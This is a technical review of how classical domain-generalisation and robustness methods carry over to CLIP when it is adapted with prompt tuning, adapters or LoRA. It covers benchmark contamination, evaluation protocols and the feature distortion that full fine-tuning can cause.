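# Adapting classical robustness methods to large pretrained models through prompt tuning and adapters

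## Distribution shift, robust training and the small modules that adapt pretrained models

Distribution shift is a difference between a machine-learning model's training data and the data people later use it on. It often lowers accuracy. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) gives two standard examples: driving systems that struggle in light or weather unlike that in their training footage, and medical systems that work at the hospital that supplied their training data but fail at other health centres. Over the 2010s, researchers proposed dozens of training methods to limit this loss of accuracy. Nearly all assumed that training could change every weight in the network.

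Many people now start instead from a pretrained model, a large network that someone else has trained on broad data, and adapt it to their task. They can continue training all its weights (full fine-tuning) or use fewer resources with parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of parameters, often well under one per cent of the total. A method designed to train eighty million weights may behave quite differently when it can adjust only a few thousand. It may also have less to fix, since a pretrained model can be fairly robust before adaptation.

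### Three kinds of shift

The word "robust" covers protection against at least three different things, and a method built for one of them may do nothing for another.

Most research on domain generalisation studies how models handle a new domain, meaning a source of data with its own style or conditions, such as sketches, photographs or one hospital's scans. The aim is to train a model on several domains so that it works on one it never trained on. For example, a classifier might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons of dogs, horses and guitars, and then have to recognise the same kinds of object in sketches. Unlike domain adaptation, which is an easier problem, domain generalisation allows no data from the test domain during training, not even unlabelled images.

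The distribution can shift when only the mix of groups changes, without any new kind of picture. The usual example has two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, and two backgrounds, water and land. If 95 per cent of the training birds in each class appear on their natural background, a classifier that uses only the background scores 95 per cent in training. Its accuracy drops to 50 per cent where the backgrounds are evenly mixed, and it gets every picture of a waterbird on land wrong. The correlation between background and label is spurious, meaning that it holds in training but not in use. The sensible figure to report is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever pairing of label and background the model classifies least accurately.

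Adversarial inputs are altered deliberately to make a model fail. For example, an attacker with access to a model can start with a photograph it correctly labels as a dog, compute which direction of change in each pixel raises the model's loss, and shift every pixel slightly in that direction. The picture still looks like the same dog to a person, but the model now labels it as something else. Such pictures almost never occur naturally, so good results on sketches, or on pictures of waterbirds against land backgrounds, are weak evidence that a model can withstand these attacks.

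*Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) describes the natural shifts in terms of probabilities. With $x$ the input and $y$ the label, training and test data can differ in $P(x)$, as with a new style of image; in $P(y)$, the frequency of the classes; or in $P(y \mid x)$, when a spurious cue stops predicting the label. These categories overlap in practice. Colored MNIST, a synthetic set of handwritten digits in two colours, counts as a domain generalisation dataset, but its domains differ in how strongly colour correlates with the label (0.1, 0.3 or 0.9), so it resembles the waterbirds more than the sketches.

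### The classical methods

The baseline for every robust method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is just ordinary training: minimise the average loss over the training examples, whatever domain or group they come from. Most of the robust methods that people have since tried on pretrained models belong to one of these families:

- Invariance penalties add a term to the loss that grows when the model's internal features, or the best classifier on top of them, differ from one training domain to another.
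- Group reweighting puts more weight on the groups or domains with the largest errors, and its best-known version is group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO).
- Domain-specific components give each training domain some parameters of its own, such as separate normalisation layers, and combine them when an image from an unknown domain arrives.
- Flat-minimum search and weight averaging aim for a solution whose loss stays low when the weights move a little, in the hope that it also survives a change in the data.
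- Adversarial training generates altered inputs against the current state of the model, and trains on those.

The list is incomplete. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also review meta-learning and much work on data augmentation, which overlaps with several items on the list.

### How CLIP turns sentences into a classifier

CLIP is the most common pretrained model in this research. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

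CLIP has two encoders, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns text into a vector of the same length. At each training step, Radford and colleagues compared every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs, about a billion combinations. Training raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for matching pairs and lowered it for all the others.

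Nothing in this involves a fixed list of classes. To classify an image, one writes a sentence for each candidate class, typically "A photo of a dog." and so on, and checks which sentence fits best. Let $f$ be the image vector and $w_i$ the text vector for class $i$. Then

$$p(y=i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(w_i, f)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\cos(w_j, f)/\tau)}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\tau$, the temperature, is a number that pretraining has already set. The predicted class is the one with the highest cosine, and the temperature only controls how confident the probabilities are. They can be very confident. Radford and colleagues let $1/\tau$ rise as far as 100, and at that limit two classes with cosines of 0.30 and 0.25 get probabilities of about 99.3 and 0.7 per cent. The same rule sets the target for an attack on CLIP, and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*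 (2026) still starts from it: altered pixels succeed once they bring the image vector closer to a wrong sentence than to the right one.

The $K$ vectors from CLIP's text encoder act as the weights of a linear classifier on the image features. They can be computed once and reused for every image. A linear probe, the usual comparison, freezes the same image encoder but learns the weights from labelled examples instead of deriving them from text.

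This zero-shot classification, which uses no training images for the task, reached 76.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, the standard thousand-class photo benchmark. That matches the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. Radford and colleagues also found zero-shot CLIP much more robust than supervised ImageNet models of equal accuracy. However, it did poorly on satellite images, tumour detection and counting objects, and its accuracy depended on the wording of the prompt. Writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name added 1.3 points on ImageNet, and combining 80 differently worded prompts added another 3.5. These weaknesses gave people a reason to adapt CLIP, and the prompt was an obvious place to start.

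### Prompts, adapters and LoRA

Prompt tuning replaces the words of the prompt with numbers that training can adjust. A text encoder begins by turning each word (strictly, each token) into a vector, which in CLIP's base text encoder is 512 numbers long. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, keep the class name as it is and put $M$ learnable vectors in front of it:

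$$t_i = [V]_1 [V]_2 \dots [V]_M [\text{CLASS}_i]$$

This method is called Context Optimization, or CoOp. The frozen text encoder turns $t_i$ into $w_i$, and classification uses the same formula as before. The gradient of the classification loss is backpropagated through the text encoder, but training updates only the vectors $V$. By default, all classes share 16 vectors, so training adjusts 16 × 512 = 8,192 numbers. A variant gives each class its own context, which multiplies this count by the number of classes.

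With 16 labelled images per class, CoOp was on average around 15 percentage points more accurate than hand-written prompts across 11 datasets. The gain was more than 45 points on EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset on which zero-shot CLIP is weak. Zhou and colleagues also reported that CoOp was more accurate than zero-shot CLIP under domain shift.

*Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) then identified a weakness in CoOp: the learned context worked badly for classes of the same dataset that training had left out. The remedy, CoCoOp, makes the prompt depend on the image. A two-layer network $h_\theta$ takes in the image vector, and its output shifts every context vector. In the notation of *CoPL* (2023),

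$$v_m(x) = v_m + h_\theta(x).$$

The drawback is that the text vectors now differ from image to image, so the model must compute them for each image instead of reusing stored ones. CoCoOp did much better than CoOp on the left-out classes, and the paper also reports stronger domain generalisation. These results are separate because a new class name is not one of the three shifts described earlier, although prompt-tuning papers often use "generalisation" for both.

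CoOp and CoCoOp change only $w$, so the image vector $f$ for a given picture stays exactly what pretrained CLIP computes. Visual prompts change $f$. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains*, a survey by Li, Li and colleagues (2025), describes two forms. One places extra learned vectors alongside the image patches at the input of a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. The other puts learned patterns of visible pixels in the image itself. Other methods put learned vectors into the intermediate layers of both encoders.

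An adapter is a small trainable module inserted into a frozen network. In the usual design, it reduces a layer's output to a few dimensions, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result to the original size and adds it to the layer's original output. A lighter variant sits after the encoder and corrects only the final vector. Li and colleagues write it as $v^* = v + \alpha\,\Phi(v)$, where $v$ is CLIP's image vector, $\Phi$ is the small module and $\alpha$ is the weight of the correction. Setting $\alpha$ to zero leaves CLIP's output unchanged.

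Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, inserts no new layer and instead updates the existing weight matrices in a restricted way. A layer normally multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_0$. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ has $k$ rows and $d$ columns, then $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $B$ has $k$ rows and $r$ columns, where $r$ is the rank. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 weights. At rank 2, $A$ and $B$ have 1,536 entries each, or 3,072 in all, which is about half of one per cent of that number. The restriction is severe because $Ax$ is just two numbers, which $B$ turns into a change in the output along two directions that are the same for every input. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and discard $A$ and $B$, so the adapted model needs no more computation to run than the original. A bottleneck adapter can't be merged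 into $W_0$ this way because it includes a nonlinear step.

The saving is of the same order across a whole network. In *Domain Generalization using Large Pretrained Models with Mixture-of-Adapters*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2023) applied rank-2 LoRA to a CLIP image encoder and trained 0.11 million of its 85.9 million parameters.

### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

By 2020, results in domain generalisation were hard to compare because researchers tested new algorithms with different networks, datasets and amounts of tuning, sometimes without explaining how they had tuned them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to test the algorithms under the same conditions. It uses leave-one-domain-out evaluation, which trains on all but one domain of a dataset, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this for every domain. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per algorithm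 for each test domain and ran the whole study three times with new random choices. The first version covered nine algorithms and 45,900 trained networks, and the conference version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), covered fourteen algorithms and 58,000 networks.

Two of the seven datasets are synthetic variations on handwritten digits. The other five became the usual test set, and Lee and colleagues use the same five for CLIP. The last column gives ERM's accuracy in the 2021 version, with hyperparameters chosen on held-out data from the training domains.

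| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes | ERM accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 | 85.5 |
| VLCS | four photo collections | 10,729 | 5 | 77.5 |
| OfficeHome | art, clip art, product images, real photos | 15,588 | 65 | 66.5 |
| Terra Incognita | wildlife camera traps at four locations | 24,788 | 10 | 46.1 |
| DomainNet | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photos, sketches | 586,575 | 345 | 40.9 |

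Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no algorithm outperformed ERM by more than one point. ERM averaged 66.6 per cent over all seven datasets. The best algorithm was CORAL, which penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the features, and it averaged 67.5 per cent. Group DRO averaged 64.8 per cent.

"Small and uncertain gains" over ERM seems a fairer summary than "no gains". When hyperparameters were chosen by cross-validation over the training domains instead, CORAL scored 65.0 and ERM 63.2. The two digit datasets also dilute the comparison, because almost every method ties on them. Averaging the published figures for just the five datasets in the table gives 64.6 for CORAL and 63.3 for ERM. However, no improvement over ERM was statistically significant with the number of runs performed.

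For pretrained models, the source of ERM's strength probably matters more than the ranking. Moving from an 18-layer ResNet to a 50-layer one added 3.7 points, several times what the best algorithm added. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, performance on new domains depends mainly on the network's original ImageNet accuracy. On the five datasets in the table, DomainBed was already a study of pretrained models, though they were smaller and nearly all their weights were trained. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also pointed out that many robust methods behave like ERM under some settings. Tuning can select such settings, for instance by pushing a penalty coefficient towards zero, so a method that ties with ERM may have been effectively switched off.

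*ERM++* (2023) has since raised the baseline. It kept the ERM objective but made better use of the training data, chose model parameters more carefully and regularised the weights, and reported a gain of over 5 per cent on five multi-domain datasets. DomainBed's scores are therefore too dated to serve as the baseline for new methods. Domain contamination is also a concern with CLIP, since its 400 million web images may well include the sketches and clip art that are treated as unseen in a test.

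### What it means for a method to transfer

A claim that a classical method "transfers" to prompts or LoRA may mean only that one can compute its loss and that gradients reach the trainable parameters. Even this can fail, sometimes without raising an error. For example, CORAL's penalty normally depends on the image features, which CoOp never changes. When the two are combined, the penalty is constant, its gradient with respect to the prompt is zero, and training proceeds exactly as it would with ERM. Visual prompts and LoRA in the image encoder do change the image features, so the same penalty can affect training.

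Group reweighting has no such difficulty, because it needs only the loss on each example and a group label. Flat-minimum search can also be used with any module, but it then perturbs only the 8,192 prompt parameters, or the entries of $A$ and $B$. A solution that is flat in those few directions need not be flat in the full set of weights.

A robust method's added gain measures whether it still helps. This is the method's score minus that of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), with the same trained parameters and tuning budget. Results from Lee and colleagues illustrate why the trained parameters have to match. Using plain ERM on the five datasets, they averaged 67.1 per cent with full fine-tuning of a CLIP image encoder and 74.7 per cent with rank-2 LoRA. A hypothetical robust objective that reached 75.0 per cent with LoRA would appear to gain 7.9 points over the fully fine-tuned baseline,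 but 7.6 of those points would come from LoRA, leaving an added gain of 0.3.

The methods being compared also need the same tuning budget, since ERM outperformed published methods in DomainBed partly because it was carefully tuned.

A method with a positive added gain can still do worse than the pretrained model without fine-tuning. In a preliminary test, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues fine-tuned models on DomainNet's sketches and tested them on its photographs, paintings and clip art. None of the existing robust fine-tuning methods they compared did better on those three domains than the zero-shot model. The zero-shot score requires no fine-tuning, so any such comparison should include it alongside ERM's.

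## Choosing test data the pretrained model has not seen

Domain generalisation requires a test domain that is new to the model. For a network pretrained on ImageNet, leaving sketches out of the fine-tuning data came close to ensuring this, because ImageNet is almost all photographs. With CLIP, leaving them out only ensures that the prompt or the low-rank matrices were not trained on sketches. The frozen weights may already have learned from millions of other sketches. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that anyone who starts from a pretrained model indirectly uses all of its pretraining data.

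### Copied images and familiar styles

The simplest kind of leak is a copied image, where the pretraining data contain a test image or a near-duplicate of one. Domain contamination is broader and occurs when the pretraining data contain the style or conditions of the test domain. For example, a model tested on recognising a pencil drawing of a dog may have been pretrained on thousands of pencil drawings of horses and teapots. Those drawings can help the model even if it has never seen a test image.

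Removing near-copies of test images from the pretraining data leaves most of the contamination in place. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a dataset from which an earlier study had removed images closely resembling those in six common test sets. At least 6.4 per cent of the remaining 187 million images were renditions, meaning drawings, paintings, clip art and other depictions that simplify or flatten the texture of real objects. CLIP models trained on this dataset did well on sketches, but because they had seen renditions in training, that result is not clear evidence of real generalisation.

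### How much CLIP depends on having seen the style

To measure the effect, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch without renditions. The original CLIP's training images are not public, so they used LAION-400M, an open collection of image-text pairs from the web. Removing near-duplicates left about 200 million pairs, which they call LAION-200M.

They then needed a classifier that could recognise style. One annotator sorted 19,000 LAION images into natural, rendition and ambiguous, mainly by texture. A blurry or altered photograph still counted as natural if its fine texture survived, while a collage of photographs and drawings counted as ambiguous. The team trained several classifiers, all built on a large CLIP model, on 13,000 of these images. They kept the best one for natural images, a fine-tuned CLIP encoder with three outputs, and the best one for renditions, a density-ratio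 classifier, which estimates how much more probable an image is under one distribution than under another.

Both classifiers had to be strict because a few per cent of stray sketches would spoil the experiment. Mayilvahanan and colleagues set the thresholds so that 98 per cent of the accepted validation images were correct. At those thresholds, the classifiers found only 41 per cent of the natural images and 35 per cent of the renditions. The estimate that 7.9 per cent of LAION-200M (about 16 million images) is renditions is therefore a lower bound. It rises to 13.9 per cent with ordinary thresholds. For ImageNet's training set, the estimates are 0.4 per cent with the strict thresholds and 1.2 per cent with the ordinary ones.

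The accepted images became two datasets: LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mainly compared a CLIP model trained on LAION-Natural with one trained on a random sample of LAION-200M of the same size. They tested both without fine-tuning, on ImageNet and DomainNet test sets that they had cleaned with the same classifiers. The model trained only on natural images was slightly more accurate on photographs, at 39.7 per cent against 37.0, but much less accurate on renditions, at 17.8 per cent against 39.6. Replacing 13 million of its training images with renditions raised its accuracy on renditions to 40.8 per cent and barely changed its accuracy on photographs.

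This is strong evidence that CLIP does well on sketches and paintings largely because it trained on sketches and paintings. But some ability does transfer from photographs, since 17.8 per cent accuracy is still far above chance on test sets with 200 or more classes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also did not control which objects appear in each dataset, so part of the loss could come from objects that people draw more often than they photograph. The models were small by current standards, but the relative loss stayed about the same as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, which makes it less likely that scale alone would remove it.

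The test sets were also mixed. Of 1,000 hand-labelled images from DomainNet's photograph domain, 111 were renditions, and of 1,000 from its painting domain, 101 were natural images. Someone who trains on DomainNet's photographs and tests on its paintings is therefore testing partly on photographs. This probably explains why the model trained on LAION-Natural scored 22.0 per cent on the uncleaned renditions, about four points more than on the cleaned ones.

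### Changing the pretraining instead of the test

Training the 28 or so CLIP models for these experiments took about 8,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, so retraining is impractical as a routine check. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, used a check that needs much less computation. They compared a linear probe with full fine-tuning on networks pretrained on ImageNet, using ERM for both. The probe cannot learn new features, so if it does as well as full fine-tuning on the test domain, pretraining probably supplied most of the accuracy.

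On PACS sketches, the probe scored 45.9 per cent and full fine-tuning 77.1, so fine-tuning on the training domains clearly helped. On PACS photographs, the probe scored 97.7 and fine-tuning 97.4. Averaged over the four OfficeHome domains, the probe scored 67.9 and fine-tuning 65.5. Yu and colleagues also measured how far several of the domains lie from ImageNet, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images in a network's feature space. Compared with fine-tuning, the probe tended to do better on domains closer to ImageNet. The distance was 57 for OfficeHome's real photographs and 210 for PACS sketches.

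A probe can also outperform full fine-tuning because fine-tuning can distort good pretrained features, whether or not the test domain leaked into the pretraining data. A strong probe is therefore better read as a warning that the test is a poor measure of learning from the training domains than as proof of contamination.

Yu and colleagues recommend comparing algorithms on networks with self-supervised pretraining, which learns from images without labels, or on networks with no pretraining at all. With a self-supervised ResNet-50, the probe lost its advantage on OfficeHome, scoring 43.4 per cent against 57.3 for full fine-tuning. But that network was also trained on ImageNet, so it had learned from the same style of photographs, only without the class labels. The recommendation is also poorly suited to prompt tuning, because a network pretrained without text has no text encoder to prompt.

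Changing the pretraining reordered the ten algorithms that Yu and colleagues compared. With the self-supervised ResNet-50, Fishr fell from third place to eighth, below ERM, and RSC rose from seventh to second. Some of this reordering may be noise, since only 0.2 points separated second place from sixth in a further comparison with a self-supervised vision transformer. SWAD, which averages weights along the training run, was more consistent. It came first with every kind of pretraining and beat ERM by 2.0 to 3.3 points.

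### Finding what CLIP knows least well

It is also possible to keep CLIP and look for test images that it has not learned to recognise. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, first tried the obvious approach, which is to find each test image's nearest neighbour in LAION-400M. The similarity between the two predicted accuracy after fine-tuning only weakly. A much better predictor was the alignment score,

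$$\text{AlignmentScore}(I,T) = \cos\big(f_I(I),\, f_T(T)\big),$$

where $f_I(I)$ is the image vector and $f_T(T)$ is the text vector for a sentence with the correct class name, both taken from CLIP before any fine-tuning.

Teterwak and colleagues used this score to divide the images in DomainBed's five photographic and artistic datasets. They dropped images below 0.15, where too many labels were wrong, and those above 0.4, where the class name was often written in the picture. They called the remaining images "in-pretraining" if they scored above 0.21 and "out-of-pretraining" if they scored below it. This threshold is a judgement call that falls roughly where accuracy begins to climb.

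After training on the undivided data, ERM averaged 71.1 per cent on the well-aligned images and 47.0 on the poorly aligned ones. CLIPood, which keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original CLIP, scored 84.7 and 57.1. A model that also trained on the test domain reached 91.0 and 75.8. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods rely on pretrained features and do not learn new ones that generalise.

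That seems slightly too strong, since the best methods still beat ERM by about 10 points on the poorly aligned images. Much of the remaining shortfall also comes from one dataset, Terra Incognita, which consists of camera-trap photos of wildlife. On the poorly aligned images, the best combination of methods scores 18.6 points below the model trained on the test domain, but only 8.7 points below it when averaged over the other four datasets.

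The name "out-of-pretraining" can also mislead. The alignment score measures how well CLIP matches an image to its label, and a low score can have causes other than the image being missing from the pretraining data. Teterwak and colleagues examined the images and found that small objects and busy surroundings also lower the score. Even the model that had trained on the test domain did 15 points worse on the low-scoring images. The split is therefore useful for identifying images that are hard for CLIP, but it doesn't establish that they are unseen. Teterwak and colleagues also didn't test prompts, adapters or LoRA.

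In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sorted whole datasets instead. They built the evaluation to test their training method, CLIP-DCA, which tries to separate class features from domain features. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 datasets, counting each domain of a benchmark such as PACS separately. The datasets range from handwritten digits and cartoons to satellite images, aircraft models and tissue slides, and include ImageNet's validation set and four variants of it.

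Each dataset's score for distance from ImageNet is the average of an image score and a text score. The image score comes from a network whose uncertainty grows as images differ more from the ImageNet data used to calibrate it. For the text score, CLIP classifies the target dataset's images using the class names from both ImageNet and the target dataset. The score is the total probability CLIP assigns to names found only in the target dataset.

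Son and colleagues report a correlation of −0.756 between this combined score and performance after fine-tuning, but they plot performance as the change in accuracy from zero-shot CLIP. The correlation with accuracy after fine-tuning, calculated from their results for each dataset, is only about −0.18. The score therefore predicts how much fine-tuning on ImageNet will help or hurt. Ordinary fine-tuning cut accuracy from 52.2 to 20.0 per cent on Stanford Cars, which scores 87.5, but hardly changed it on PACS photographs, which score 54.8.

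A dataset can be far from ImageNet but close to CLIP's pretraining data. Food-101 is one of the farthest datasets from ImageNet, with a score of 85.6, yet zero-shot CLIP classifies 80.2 per cent of its images correctly, presumably because the web has so many captioned pictures of food. Low scores can also be misleading. Microscope images of possible tumours scored 40.0, which puts them closer to ImageNet than ImageNet-Sketch, at 42.8.

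### Making CLIP forget a domain

Son and colleagues also tried to remove a domain from CLIP after pretraining, which takes much less compute than retraining without it. They attached a small classifier to the image encoder and trained it to distinguish DomainNet images from random noise. A gradient reversal layer flipped the sign of the classifier's gradient before it reached the encoder, so the encoder learned to make the two indistinguishable. They also trained CLIP on 595,000 ordinary image-caption pairs during this process to preserve its other abilities. They chose DomainNet because it was not among the 33 test sets, and unlearning the test sets directly would have unfairly disadvantaged methods that stay close to the pretrained weights.

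Zero-shot accuracy fell from 57.9 per cent to 45.5 on DomainNet's sketches and from 64.3 to 53.0 on its clip art. These are real losses, but the model still recognises nearly half the sketches, so it is hardly equivalent to a model that never saw any.

As a side effect, the procedure lowered average accuracy on the 33 test sets from 51.1 per cent to 45.5. Training on the captions alone, without the unlearning, accounted for only 1.4 points of that drop. Accuracy fell from 52.2 to 30.6 on Stanford Cars and from 80.2 to 66.3 on Food-101, although neither consists of drawings. On PACS sketches it fell from 83.3 to 30.0, but ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, which contains almost no sketches, raised it again to 71.1. This suggests that the procedure had suppressed much of the model's knowledge of sketches without erasing it.

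The experiment is still relevant here because it includes prompt tuning. With the original weights, CoOp and an adapter method did best on the datasets farthest from ImageNet, while every method that trained the whole network did worse there than zero-shot CLIP. Averaged over the published scores for all 33 datasets, CoOp raised accuracy from 51.1 to 52.4 per cent. After unlearning, CoOp and zero-shot CLIP both averaged 45.5 per cent. This would be expected if a short prompt mainly helps CLIP use what it learned in pretraining, but a difference of about one point is weak evidence.

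### When familiar data are welcome

Yu and colleagues recommend using the strongest pretrained weights available when the goal is test performance. Someone who wants to sort clip art, for example, has no reason to give up a model that has already learned from millions of pieces of clip art just to get an uncontaminated test score. A contaminated test is fair as long as the pretraining data covers the data in use as well as it covers the test data.

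Excluding familiar data serves two other purposes. It helps researchers find out whether a robust method learns anything from its training domains that carries over to new ones, and it helps them predict performance on data that the web doesn't supply, such as scans from a new type of machine. Teterwak and colleagues expect that large pretrained models will always fail on some specialised data of this sort.

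Contamination can still bias a comparison when every method starts from the same pretrained model. In Teterwak and colleagues' tests on PACS, zero-shot CLIP scored 97.0 per cent and full fine-tuning with ERM scored 85.2. A method could therefore beat ERM by almost 12 points just by leaving CLIP's weights unchanged, but doing so might gain nothing on a domain absent from CLIP's pretraining data.

### Choosing a test set

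A quick way to judge a candidate is to compare zero-shot accuracy with the accuracy of a model that has also trained on the test domain. The difference is roughly the room that a robust method has to show an improvement. These figures, in per cent, come from Teterwak and colleagues' tests on the undivided datasets:

| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | ERM | Best robust method | Trained on the test domain too | Room above zero-shot |
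| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS | 97.0 | 85.2 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 0.2 |
| OfficeHome | 85.4 | 75.0 | 88.3 | 86.2 | 0.8 |
| VLCS | 82.4 | 77.9 | 83.4 | 87.9 | 5.5 |
| DomainNet | 59.5 | 50.5 | 63.6 | 70.4 | 10.9 |
| Terra Incognita | 33.2 | 39.0 | 58.5 | 92.4 | 59.2 |

PACS and OfficeHome are too easy for this CLIP model. VLCS is not much better, particularly because about 12 per cent of its images had alignment scores below the point where wrong labels became too common. Terra Incognita is the most informative of the five datasets, because CLIP does badly on it and training on the right data would fix most of the errors.

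High zero-shot accuracy is the clearest sign that a test is too easy. Other warning signs are that zero-shot CLIP beats ERM, a linear probe matches full fine-tuning, or the best method already matches a model trained on the test domain. Low zero-shot accuracy is weaker evidence that the pretrained model has not seen similar data. CLIP gets 16.1 per cent on a set of aircraft variants, but this may be because captions rarely use the class names, rather than because the web has few images of aircraft.

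A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Decide whether the aim is to predict performance in a known use or to find out what a method learns. In the first case, test on a sample of the data from that use, familiar or not. The remaining steps are for the second.
2. Look for the style of the test domain in the pretraining data, and not only for copies of the test images. If the data are open, label a random sample by hand and train a style classifier on it. At the speed that Mayilvahanan and colleagues report, 19,000 labels take one person 19 to 25 hours. If the data are closed, assume that they include any style common on the web.
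3. Measure zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy of a model trained on the test domain, and prefer domains where the gap between them is wide.
4. Look at the images, especially those with the lowest alignment scores. Remove wrong labels and pictures that belong to another domain.
5. Fix the hyperparameters without using the test domain, and test each trained model on several domains. Yu and colleagues found that choosing settings by test accuracy inflated the result by 1.26 points on one group of domains when they chose for a single domain at a time, and by 0.72 when one choice had to serve three. Repeated testing on the same benchmark leaks information too, so a domain that nobody has used for development is worth keeping for the end.
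6. Report well-aligned and poorly aligned images separately, next to the overall score. The alignment scores should come from the same pretrained model that is being adapted, because another model may find different images hard.

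## Choosing how much of the model to train

Training fewer of a pretrained model's weights saves memory. Many researchers also expect it to help under distribution shift, because a model that can barely change should keep most of what it learned in pretraining. Testing that expectation requires varying which parameters are trained while keeping the objective at plain ERM.

### How full fine-tuning can damage good features

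*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared full fine-tuning with a linear probe on ten distribution shifts. In one, the models were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, paintings and clip art; in another, they were trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1 per cent accuracy on data like the training data, compared with 82.9 for the probe. On the shifted data the probe did better, averaging 66.2 per cent against 59.3 for full fine-tuning. A badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain this result, because Kumar and colleagues tried six rates for most datasets and kept the one that did best on held-out data from the training distribution.

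They call their explanation feature distortion. It is easiest to follow in a linear model, where a matrix $B$ turns the input $x$ into features and a head $v$ turns the features into a prediction, $v^\top Bx$. With squared loss, the gradient for one training example $(x, y)$ is

$$\nabla_B = 2\,(v^\top Bx - y)\; v\, x^\top.$$

The term in brackets is the current error, which is usually large at first if the head is randomly initialised. The factor $v$ makes the features move along the head's direction, which is initially random. The factor $x^\top$ restricts the change to directions that occur in the training inputs. An input orthogonal to all of them keeps its pretrained features, but the head has adjusted to the altered features of the training inputs.

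For example, suppose the true output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$ and pretraining has found the ideal feature, $x_1 + x_2$. Only the head weight $v$ remains to be learned, and its correct value is 2. Every training example, however, has $x_2 = 0$. A linear probe learns $v = 2$ and is correct on every input. Full fine-tuning from $v = 0$ can also change the feature, now written $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$. It fits the training data as soon as $v b_1 = 2$. With very small steps, gradient descent ends at $v \approx 1.25$ and $b_1 \approx 1.60$, while $b_2$ stays at 1. For the input $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$, the fine-tuned model therefore predicts about 1.25 instead of 2.

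Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, because this result already assumes infinitesimally small steps. Stopping early doesn't help either, because $v$ rises from 0 to 1.25 and is further from 2 at every earlier point. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that if the pretrained features are perfect, then under mild conditions the probe has no error on shifted data, while full fine-tuning from a random head has some error at every step. Their lower bound on that error increases with $|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$, which measures how poorly the initial head $v_0$ aligns with the ideal head $v_\star$.

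The remedy is to train a linear probe first and use it as the starting head for full fine-tuning. In the example, $v$ then starts at 2, so the error is zero and the feature never changes. Across the ten real shifts, this two-stage procedure averaged 85.7 per cent on familiar data and 68.9 per cent on shifted data, beating both simpler methods. It also trains every weight, which is evidence against the idea that robustness requires freezing weights.

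Three of the ten shifts account for most of the probe's seven-point average lead. The probe scored 79.7 against full fine-tuning's 55.5 on DomainNet, 70.6 against 52.4 on ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions) and 45.7 against 27.8 on ImageNet-A (photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong). Its lead averages just over one point on the other seven. Full fine-tuning scored higher on CIFAR-10.1, at 92.3 against 82.7, but that test set closely replicates the original CIFAR-10. Full fine-tuning could also do better when the pretrained features were weaker.

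The direct measurements of distortion are less impressive than the accuracy figures. On a dataset of animal photographs whose test species differ from the training species, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. Starting from a trained head had a much larger effect, cutting both distances to about 0.001.

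Prompt tuning for CLIP avoids a randomly initialized head because the text encoder supplies the classifier. With LoRA, someone may still put a new, random classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder. The low-rank matrices then receive gradients from that classifier too, although they can change the encoder in fewer ways than full fine-tuning can.

### Freezing most of CLIP

Lee and colleagues used DomainBed's five photographic and artistic datasets to test a range of options between a linear probe and full fine-tuning. With OpenAI's original CLIP and its base-size image encoder, ViT-B/16, the linear probe averaged 70.7 per cent. They also tried bias tuning, which trains only the constants that each layer adds to its output. Training the biases in the attention layers raised the average to 74.8, and adding those in the MLP layers (the small fully connected networks between attention layers)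 raised it to 75.4, with about 100,000 trained parameters in total. They report 61.1 for full fine-tuning, which trains 85.8 million parameters.

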